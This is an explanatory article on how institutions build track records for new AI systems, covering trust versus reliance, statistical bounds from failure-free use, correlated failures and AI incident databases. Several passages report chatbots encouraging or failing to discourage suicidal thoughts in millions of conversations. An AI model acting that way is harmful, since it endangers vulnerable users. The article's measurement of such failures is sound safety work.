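# How institutions build track records for new AI systems

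## What is a track record, and when does it justify trust?

A track record is an account of what a system did over a known amount of use, under known conditions, with its failures counted. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long kept such records. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) credits systematic monitoring of incidents with making those fields safer. Artificial intelligence has no comparable history. General-purpose chatbots came into wide public use only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and companies now also use the models behind them as agents, programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Anyone deciding whether to use, license or insure such a system can test it first, but a test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Other situations arise in ordinary use, so someone has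 to monitor how the system handles them.

### The five parts of a record

A usable record has five parts:

1. exposure: the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, such as miles, tasks or patients;
2. outcomes: what happened in that use, with a fixed rule for what counts as a failure;
3. conditions of use: who used the system, where and for what;
4. version: the particular combination of model, instructions, tools and safeguards that was running;
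5. how cases entered the record: who looked for failures, by what means, and which ones they would have missed.

Most of the list comes from *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what has to match before anyone can compare deployed AI systems. The list adds version because suppliers change AI systems often and a record belongs to the version that produced it. It leaves out the paper's requirement for a comparator, such as human drivers, because that belongs more to the claims people make from a record than to the record itself.

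Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent decide refunds. In March the agent decides 10,000 requests, staff check every one, and they find three wrong amounts. The basic failure rate is failures divided by exposure:

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The shop can compare this number with its clerks' error rate. It can also expect about 15 wrong refunds in the next 50,000 decisions if nothing important changes, though with only three failures to go on, the true rate could easily be twice as high. A second shop also knows of three wrong refunds, but it never counted how many decisions its agent made. The failure rate would be one in a hundred if the agent made 300 decisions, or one in a million if it made three million. The three cases prove that the agent can fail in this way, which may be all an engineer needs to fix the problem, but they don't help the owner decide whether to keep the agent.

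A record with a known denominator can still be unreliable for other reasons. If the second shop learns of errors only from complaints, it will seldom hear about customers who got too much money. A furniture sale in April could bring larger and more complicated claims than any the agent handled in March. If the supplier replaces the model on April 1, the March rate describes an agent the shop no longer uses.

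Mengesha and colleagues examined a real and much harder case, conversations in which American users bring suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a chatbot. They estimated that chatbots encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total rose even though the share of conversations that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to 33%, because conversations on the subject grew from about 4 million to 12 million. Looking only at the total would therefore have made the technology seem to be getting more dangerous. The estimates are rough because the team applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. OpenAI had also measured its models on what it called challenging conversations, so both percentages are probably too high. When the team simulated the uncertainty, the combination of rising use and a falling rate got a weight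 of only 59%.

The same case shows how much a record depends on the way cases enter it. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, and found two matching incidents for 2024, compared with an estimate in the millions. Bad replies that nobody reports don't make the news, so they don't enter the database.

Outcomes also need careful definition. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or crossed a limit set for it, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Laws and databases define these terms differently. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, found that AI use was rising substantially faster than incidents. Its incident index combines near misses with actual harms, so the finding does not show whether harm became rarer per use.

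### Relying on a system and trusting it

A low failure rate is a reason to rely on a system, but whether it is also a reason to trust the system depends on what trust is. Much later work starts from the distinction between trust and reliance that the moral philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She observed that people may keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, because they have to eat. They still rely on the shop but no longer trust it. On her account, to trust someone is to depend on that person's good will, and so to accept that they could do harm while expecting that they will not. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, merely relied on him. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

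On this view, people can rely on a refund agent, as they rely on an alarm clock, but they can't trust it unless software can have good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* collects the main objections, which are that people trust strangers without presuming their good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. The distinction between reliance and trust survives these objections, and it matters for interpreting evidence about AI because heavy use can look like trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. One student complained that AI was terrible at mathematics, and one explanation for relying on it was "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". People may also use AI because their employer requires it or because switching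 is too much trouble, as *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) points out. A system with a billion users has had a great deal of exposure, but that doesn't show that all of them trust it.

In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which is a person's response, from trustworthiness, which is the quality people have to judge in whatever they might trust. More trust is therefore a poor goal. The briefing note *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernard Madoff, who defrauded hundreds of investors over almost two decades and would only have been helped by more trust. The aim should be to place both trust and mistrust well, and O'Neill's tests for doing so are honesty, competence and reliability. A track record bears directly on competence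 and reliability, while the test of honesty applies to the people who keep the record.

In a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill also wrote that consumer rankings, one kind of record, can help people place trust only if a representative sample of respondents has judged a standardised product. Few AI systems meet either condition. The people who report failures are rarely a representative sample of users, and a product that changes from month to month is hardly standardised.

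### When trust has a warrant

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in AI without appealing to good will. A person trusts a model when she believes it will keep to some contract and accepts the risk that it may not. The contract is whatever she is counting on the model to do, and it has to be explicit. Evidence that a model keeps one contract, such as "pays the correct refund", may be worthless for judging whether it keeps another, such as "does not treat customers differently by race". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract.

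On their account, trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a polished interface. Projects with large budgets tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who trusts a model because of its interface will often be right. Her trust is still unwarranted, because she would trust the model just as much if someone made it worse and left the interface unchanged. They describe an experiment that measures people's trust, makes the model better or worse, and then measures their trust again. The amount by which trust changes is the warranted part.

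Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust that comes from following a model's reasoning from trust that comes from watching its behaviour, as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Track records produce the second kind of trust, which can be no better than the evaluation method behind it. Applied to a track record, their causal test is whether the record would have looked worse if the system had been worse. At the first shop it would have, because staff check every decision. At the second, an agent that overpaid customers twice as often might draw no extra complaints, so a clean record there would justify very little trust.

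Even a properly kept record can mislead an honest reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, in which the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. A careful owner can have good evidence for trusting a system that isn't trustworthy. Records can reduce this risk but can't eliminate it, and neither can anything else.

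### Past success as a ground for belief

Nobody can follow every step of a large computation, so people need some other reason to believe the result. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose a theory called computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's general theory of knowledge, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes another good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck. Durán and Formanek argue that a scientist may similarly believe the output of a computer simulation without inspecting each step, provided the simulation is a reliable process.

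Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: verification and validation (checking the program against its mathematics and its results against the world), agreement between differently built models, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Unlike Goldman, they also want reasons to think that these sources are themselves reliable. They regard verification and validation as strong evidence and expert opinion alone as weak, but they offer no way to measure the strength of either.

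By history, Durán and Formanek mainly mean the history of techniques, which modellers improve, discard and carry from one project to the next. A failure rate for one deployed product is narrower and more exact. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning, where this history matters more because a learned model often has no underlying theory to verify it against. Durán and Formanek warned that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another. Buijsman's *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* describes AI systems as typically reliable over a substantial local range of inputs but unreliable over all possible inputs. A good track record therefore justifies trust only if the system is still used under similar conditions.

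The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that the seriousness of errors counts as well as their number, which applies to any failure rate. If a police face-recognition program that nearly always picks out the right suspect identifies an innocent person, its failure rate barely changes, but Humphreys held that this one error can be grounds for no longer judging the program reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, adds the case of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into flight, the software tried to store a number too large for the space available, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

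Durán replies that such errors show that some of the grounds for calling the system reliable were missing, incorrect, or good only under conditions that no longer held. This is convincing for Ariane, because the software had built its good history on a rocket with a different trajectory, and attention to conditions of use would have exposed the gap. It is less convincing for the innocent suspect, because the program may have been working under its usual conditions and within its usual error rate. The problem in that case is treating all failures as equal. A record that lists outcomes by severity at least lets readers object.

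### What makes a class of systems new

People know what to compare an established technology with, but for a new one they have to choose. The choice is easier for driverless cars because human drivers use the same roads, but researchers still had to construct a human benchmark before they could judge 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. It is harder for a chatbot that answers medical questions. In a December 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information, and only about 15% of those had used a product from a healthcare provider. The right comparison might be a doctor, a web search or no advice at all, and the chatbot could look dangerous compared with one and helpful compared with another.

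New systems also fail in ways nobody anticipated. Durán recounts how NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were filed under her name. Evaluators can count only the failures they know to look for, so an early record will tend to make the system look more reliable than it is.

One model may also serve refund desks, hospitals and programmers at the same time. It builds up exposure quickly, but across many different tasks, and success at one may reveal little about another. Sharing a model also makes correlated failures possible, which are failures that tend to occur together because many uses depend on one model or one flaw. Ten thousand copies of an agent may all make the same mistake on the same afternoon, whereas the mistakes of ten thousand clerks vary from person to person.

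### Who keeps the records

Several kinds of institution collect the evidence. Public databases gather reports from the press and volunteers; the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Regulators can compel companies to report, as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does for certain crashes involving automated driving. Insurers see the losses their customers claim for and have a financial stake in how often those losses recur. Independent investigators try to establish why a particular failure happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public databases lack the activity logs and system details this work requires.

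Developers and the companies that deploy their systems have the logs and usually know the exposure, which outsiders can often only estimate. They also have the most to gain from a flattering result. Lin and colleagues would still include them, because a rigorous evaluation would often be impossible without their data. The researchers ask that operators disclose how they collected and analysed the data, and that outsiders audit the work and repeat it where they can.

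## How much trouble-free use supports a claim of reliability?

Suppose the refund agent at the first shop had made no mistakes in its 10,000 decisions in March. Its observed failure rate would be zero, but that wouldn't prove that it never gets a refund wrong. The shop can, however, calculate how high the true rate could be before a month without mistakes became implausible.

### The rule of three

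Let p be the probability that the agent gets any one refund wrong. Assume that p is the same for every refund and that refunds are independent, meaning that a mistake on one makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of a correct decision is then 1 − p, and the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%, so the shop looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

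(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 10,000 refunds without an error, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. The shop measured that same rate when its staff found three errors, so even a month with no errors would have left that rate barely plausible. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 after one failure and 7.8 after three, so the shop can claim with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 0.08%.

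Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule of three to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for series of more than 30 patients. By this rule, the risk could still be as high as 6% after 50 operations without a disaster.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this long would be trouble-free less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on how plausible the various rates were before the run.

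### Test-driving a car to prove it safe

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles by themselves between 2009 and 2015.

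Deaths are the hardest outcome to test because they are the rarest, and a clean run is the least demanding test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to go to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and to show that they were 20% better than people:

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
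| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than the human rate* | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*With an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

If the cars were only 5% better than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles to show a lower death rate. Even these figures are based on a fixed, known human rate, although that rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and police reports miss many injuries and crashes.

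A car exactly as safe as a human driver would cause three deaths on average over the 275 million miles, and would have only a one in 20 chance of causing none. A car twice as safe would have about a 22% chance of causing none. Anyone who plans to test for only the minimum distance is therefore assuming that the car is much safer than the standard it has to meet.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe before release by test-driving alone. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that nobody may be able to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road. Fleets have since grown, with Waymo alone passing 20 million miles by 2020, but the argument doesn't depend on their size. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, who defends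 the conclusion as right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without accident, assuming that the car and the way people use it stay the same.

### The limits of testing

Strigini had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft decades earlier. Regulators wanted critical equipment in civil airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in any given critical system, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

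In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see a program fail in testing if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure would not be enough to estimate the failure rate with any precision.

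Butler and Finelli then considered two ways around the problem. Programmers usually fix each bug they find, so the failure rate falls during testing, and a statistician might extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six successive bugs. When Butler and Finelli extended the fitted line, they found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Even if the trend held, finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

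The other way is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't confirm independence at extreme levels of reliability. Two versions might fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as if they were independent, and testers could run them for a century without seeing it.

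Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit in a form that is easier to remember. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer has no other reason to think it good or bad. On their model of such ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing to give it even odds of running a billion more.

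A good development method gives only limited support to a claim of very high reliability. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all ten attempts, and there is no other evidence in its favour, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding on the eleventh at 11 in 12. That is useful evidence, but far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Repairs add a further difficulty, because each one may introduce a new fault, and only more trouble-free use can show that it hasn't.

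No single limit applies to every system. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message but complained that readers had credited them with a fixed numerical ceiling. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and recognised failures correctly. Whether the limit matters also depends on how reliable the system must be. A shop that checks 3,000 refunds and finds no mistakes can claim that its AI agent gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. Many AI products handle that many cases in an ordinary week. The million-year tests become relevant when a company wants to use an AI system where a single failure could kill people.

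### What earlier evidence adds

Assessors usually have some evidence about a new system before it enters use, because its makers have tested it and may have built similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the record from use. The assessor begins with a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate is before the trial. As results come in, the assessor gives more weight to the rates that fit them well and less to those that fit them poorly.

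Suppose the shop's owner wants 95% confidence that the agent gets no more than one refund in 1,000 wrong, and earlier tests justify 90% confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000. The remaining 10% covers all higher error rates, and the tests don't show how to divide it among them. One owner assumes that a bad agent would get one refund in 100 wrong. Such an agent would almost certainly make at least one mistake in 500 refunds, so after 500 clean ones this owner is 99.9% confident. A second owner assigns the whole 10% to an error rate just above one in 1,000. An agent with that rate has a 61% chance of handling 500 refunds without a mistake, so this owner's confidence rises only to about 93%.

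Both owners were 90% sure at the start and saw the same 500 refunds. The first became more confident because of an unsupported assumption. In practice the assumption is harder to spot, because assessors often choose a smooth curve for mathematical convenience, and its shape determines what they assume. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this may do little harm when there are plenty of failures to correct the curve. With few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on it.

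Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, asks the assessor to state only what the evidence supports. It then searches all the priors that fit those statements and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give. In the simplest case the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and wants to know whether it is below a less strict limit p. After n clean uses, the lowest justifiable confidence is

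θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The formula reproduces the second owner's reasoning. It assumes that if the system meets the goal, its failure rate is exactly at the goal, and that if it doesn't, its failure rate is just above the limit, where a clean record does least to rule it out. For the shop, θ is 0.9, ε is 0.0001 and p is 0.001, so confidence reaches 95% after about 830 clean refunds, compared with the 3,000 that the rule of three would require.

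Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND question. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million.

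Conservative inference becomes much more demanding when deaths occur. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, 43 people die while the company tries to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and may look neutral, the company could support the claim after 6.4 billion miles. With conservative inference, it would need 79 billion. The researchers see the extra miles as protecting the public from unnoticed optimism in the prior.

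The reduction from 275 to 69 million miles comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence, which needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. For a refund agent, a fixed rule that blocks any payment larger than the purchase could play a similar role. Without such a safeguard, it is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence in a very low failure rate for a language model before anyone has used it.

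Some statisticians object to building caution into the estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* holds that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and warns that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. If a new operation has caused no deaths in 50 patients, the upper bound on its death rate is 6%. A hospital that relies on this bound might reject the new operation in favour of an old one with a known death rate of 2%, although the new one may well be safer. A best estimate is a better guide for choosing between treatments. A regulator deciding whether to allow a dangerous product has more reason to start from the worst case, since the harm from wrongly approving it may be irreversible.

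Zhao and colleagues show that the most pessimistic prior for estimating a system's average failure rate can be too optimistic when the assessor wants confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate. An assessor who borrows a "worst case" from a calculation that answers a different question may therefore get less protection than intended.

### When failures come together

The calculations so far assume that each use is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022) collect reasons to doubt this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. One failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause the next. A car can drive into conditions it handles badly and stay in them for miles. With AI agents, a further reason is that agents running on the same model may share its flaws.

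Suppose an agent completes a million tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent, the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. Now suppose that they came in 1,000 groups of 1,000, each group using one customer's files, and that failures within a group have a correlation of 0.05. For rare failures, this means roughly that once one task in a group has failed, each of the others has a 5% chance of failing too. Survey statisticians adjust for such grouping by dividing the number of observations by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation:

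1 + 999 × 0.05 ≈ 51

1,000,000 ÷ 51 ≈ 20,000

3 ÷ 20,000 = 150 in a million.

The million tasks provide about as much evidence as 20,000 independent ones, so the bound is some 50 times weaker. If we picture the failures arriving in bursts of about 51, a clean record is still consistent with about three bursts, or roughly 150 failures, in a million tasks.

This is an approximation, because the design effect describes how much an average varies from sample to sample, and a run with no failures is a special case. If bursts differ greatly in size, the true bound could be noticeably lower. The correlation is a bigger problem, because a record with no failures doesn't show how failures cluster. The 0.05 has to come from another source, such as the failures of an earlier system. A flaw that affects every group at once would also make the estimate far too favourable.

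Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor takes this doubt seriously, a lengthening clean record can eventually reduce the confidence they can justify. The system may keep succeeding only because conditions have stayed easy, and a longer run of successes can make this explanation more plausible relative to true reliability. Salako and Zhao also found cases in which a few failures would justify more confidence than none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in bursts.

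*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares models for a component of a driverless car and finds that the one assuming independence is the most optimistic. When the assessor has only slight doubts about independence, the models agree for longer, so the assumption can be good enough for a short record but misleading for a very long one.

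### When the log omits the type of failure

The main finding of Salako and Muhammad's August 2026 paper concerns details missing from a record. They consider a safety monitor that checks a driverless car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real one. Many logs would record only that the monitor was wrong, not which error it made. Conservative Bayesian inference always reports the lowest confidence consistent with the evidence, so an assessor might expect it to make up for the missing detail.

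Leaving the type of failure out of the log makes no difference until the monitor first fails, because there is nothing to classify. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor errs no more than about once in nine billion decisions. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a certain limit on its failure rate, and then makes one mistake. If the log omits the type of failure, the assessor can return to 95% confidence after roughly 10 billion more correct decisions. If the log records the type, a cautious assessment requires about 10 trillion, around a thousand times as many.

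A monitor can meet its overall target even if nearly all its mistakes are of one type. Suppose it has just missed a real danger. The assessor must allow that a good monitor might hardly ever do that, which makes the miss strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. If the assessor knows only that some mistake occurred, it could just as easily have been the type that good monitors make, so the evidence against this monitor looks much weaker. After a mistake of one type, no amount of further success can restore the assessor's confidence unless something rules out a good monitor that practically never makes that type of mistake.

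The method's guarantee holds only for the evidence and model the assessor supplies. If the log omits the types of failure, the lowest confidence the method gives may be higher than a complete log would justify. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every combination of failure types that could add up to the recorded total, then using the lowest. This restores the guarantee but may leave the assessor with no confidence at all, so it is better to record the type of each failure.

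The numbers use targets chosen for the example, so they illustrate the effect and do not measure the safety of any real car. The thousandfold gap is a worst case that depends on the assessor's prior beliefs. The calculation also assumes that the labels in a detailed log are correct, which is difficult to ensure when a monitor intervenes. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. Analysts then have to reconstruct what the car would have done if the monitor had not intervened, usually in a simulation, and a mistake there would record the wrong type of failure.

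## What can AI incident databases tell us?

Outsiders who want to know how AI systems fail rely largely on public databases, whose editors and software gather incidents mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018, as its founder McGregor recounts in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also covers algorithms and automation that may not count as AI.

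### How an event becomes an entry

Suppose an online shop's AI agent refuses a customer a refund she is owed. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that such a case has to pass before it appears in a public database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, and make a record that survives. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of all cases passed each filter, fewer than 2% would pass all six.

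A fatal robotaxi crash would easily pass the fourth filter, but a refused refund probably wouldn't, because few journalists would write about it. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favour sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people with the means to make themselves heard. They contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Its victims may never learn why they were refused credit, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

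Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Most submissions are news articles, and the rest include court filings, academic papers and social media posts. A human editor decides whether the report describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one, and gives each new incident a number, a title and a short description. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across, though some search systematically. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people, so the reading habits of a fairly small group have shaped its contents.

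The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. A news-monitoring service supplies clusters of articles about the same AI-related event, and a language model classifies each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated news. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article published a week later can create a second entry for the same event. Newspapers often return to an event for months, when a lawsuit begins or an investigation ends.

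In spring 2026 the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The difference is a poor measure of how much each database covers. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching OECD entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

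Less is known about how AIAAIC handles its entries. It also accepts submissions from the public, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports there and labels each incident by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The labels for cause record whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. According to the Initiative, the model's labels agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' labels agree with each other. Staff also spot-check the model's labels.

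That standard is reasonable but modest. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators kept disagreeing even after repeated work on the definitions. Accurate labels also can't correct for incidents the press doesn't cover. The tracker labels about half of all incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. A deepfake scam has to reach the public to work, whereas someone wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm may never learn of the mistake. Intentional harms could therefore make up much less than half of all AI harms.

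### What counts as one incident

The three collections differ on whether anyone has to have suffered harm:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must harm have occurred? | No | Yes for an incident, no for a hazard | No |
| Where does a near miss go? | With the incidents | With the hazards | With the incidents, if it could have caused harm |
| Who or what finds the cases? | Contributors and editors | A news service and a language model | Includes submissions from the public |

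AI incident databases can classify the same event differently. If a robotaxi runs a red light and narrowly misses a cyclist, the AI Incident Database can list it as an incident, while the OECD lists it as a hazard. The AI Incident Database's incident 8, for example, concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. An allegation is enough for an entry, because the database's editors record publicly documented claims of harm without ruling on every one, according to its editorial guide. They keep a separate category, "issues", for harms that have yet to occur or come to light. Most laws that require companies to report failures use narrower definitions.

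A chatbot with millions of users can make the same kind of mistake thousands of times, too often for editors to write an entry for each. The AI Incident Database therefore lets editors attach "variants" to an existing entry. A variant is a case with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. Editors still have to decide how much one entry should cover. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and the government eventually resigned. The whole scandal is incident 101, and it adds as much to the database's total as incident 1477, in which scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee.

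Incident reports are often too vague to support a count of harms instead of entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for self-harm cases, found 12 matching entries for 2025, and estimated how many harmful conversations each one described. Their estimates totaled between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot characters on several platforms.

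### Reading the totals

Stanford University's annual AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database, reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The 55% increase could mean that AI systems became more dangerous, that people used them more, that journalists wrote about them more, or that editors found more of the articles. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, told TIME that greater media scrutiny accounts for part of the rise. The totals for past years also change as editors add older cases. Our World in Data, which republishes the figures, warns that they probably leave out many incidents, especially where media coverage is limited.

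The OECD has found that the number of incidents in its monitor rose while their share of all AI-related events in the news stayed stable. This suggests that much of the increase came from the growth of AI news in general. The stable share doesn't show that the rate of harm per use stayed the same, because the number of AI stories is a poor measure of how much people use AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of the coverage and others a shrinking one.

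The number of entries added in a given period is easy to misread because many of them describe earlier incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. Of the first 122 on the list, only 41 have an incident date in those three months. One of the others is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. The list also includes a cluster of incidents from Kosovo, which Atherton found by searching back through the local press after seeing reports of fake election videos there. In the previous three months the database had added 109 entries, many of them older cases that Atherton found by searching news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe. The rise from 109 to 148 therefore partly reflects what one editor chose to look for.

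Two delays separate an event from its entry in a database. The first is the time between the event and the first news report of it, which the AI Incident Database charts for each incident on its *Apps and Summaries* page. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, which analyzes the database's records, reports an average delay of 170 days for driverless-car incidents and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the contrast here, because a few very late reports can raise an average a lot while hardly changing a median. The curve the researchers fitted to the driverless-car delays implies a median of about 17 days.

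The second delay, between the news report and the database entry, can last for years. A fake 2023 video of the footballer Luka Modrić entered the database only in 2026. The database will therefore nearly always show fewer incidents for the most recent months than actually occurred.

### Estimating the missing cases

If two lists of AI incidents were independent, the overlap between them could be used to estimate the total number of incidents, including those on neither list. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists do much the same with two lists of patients.

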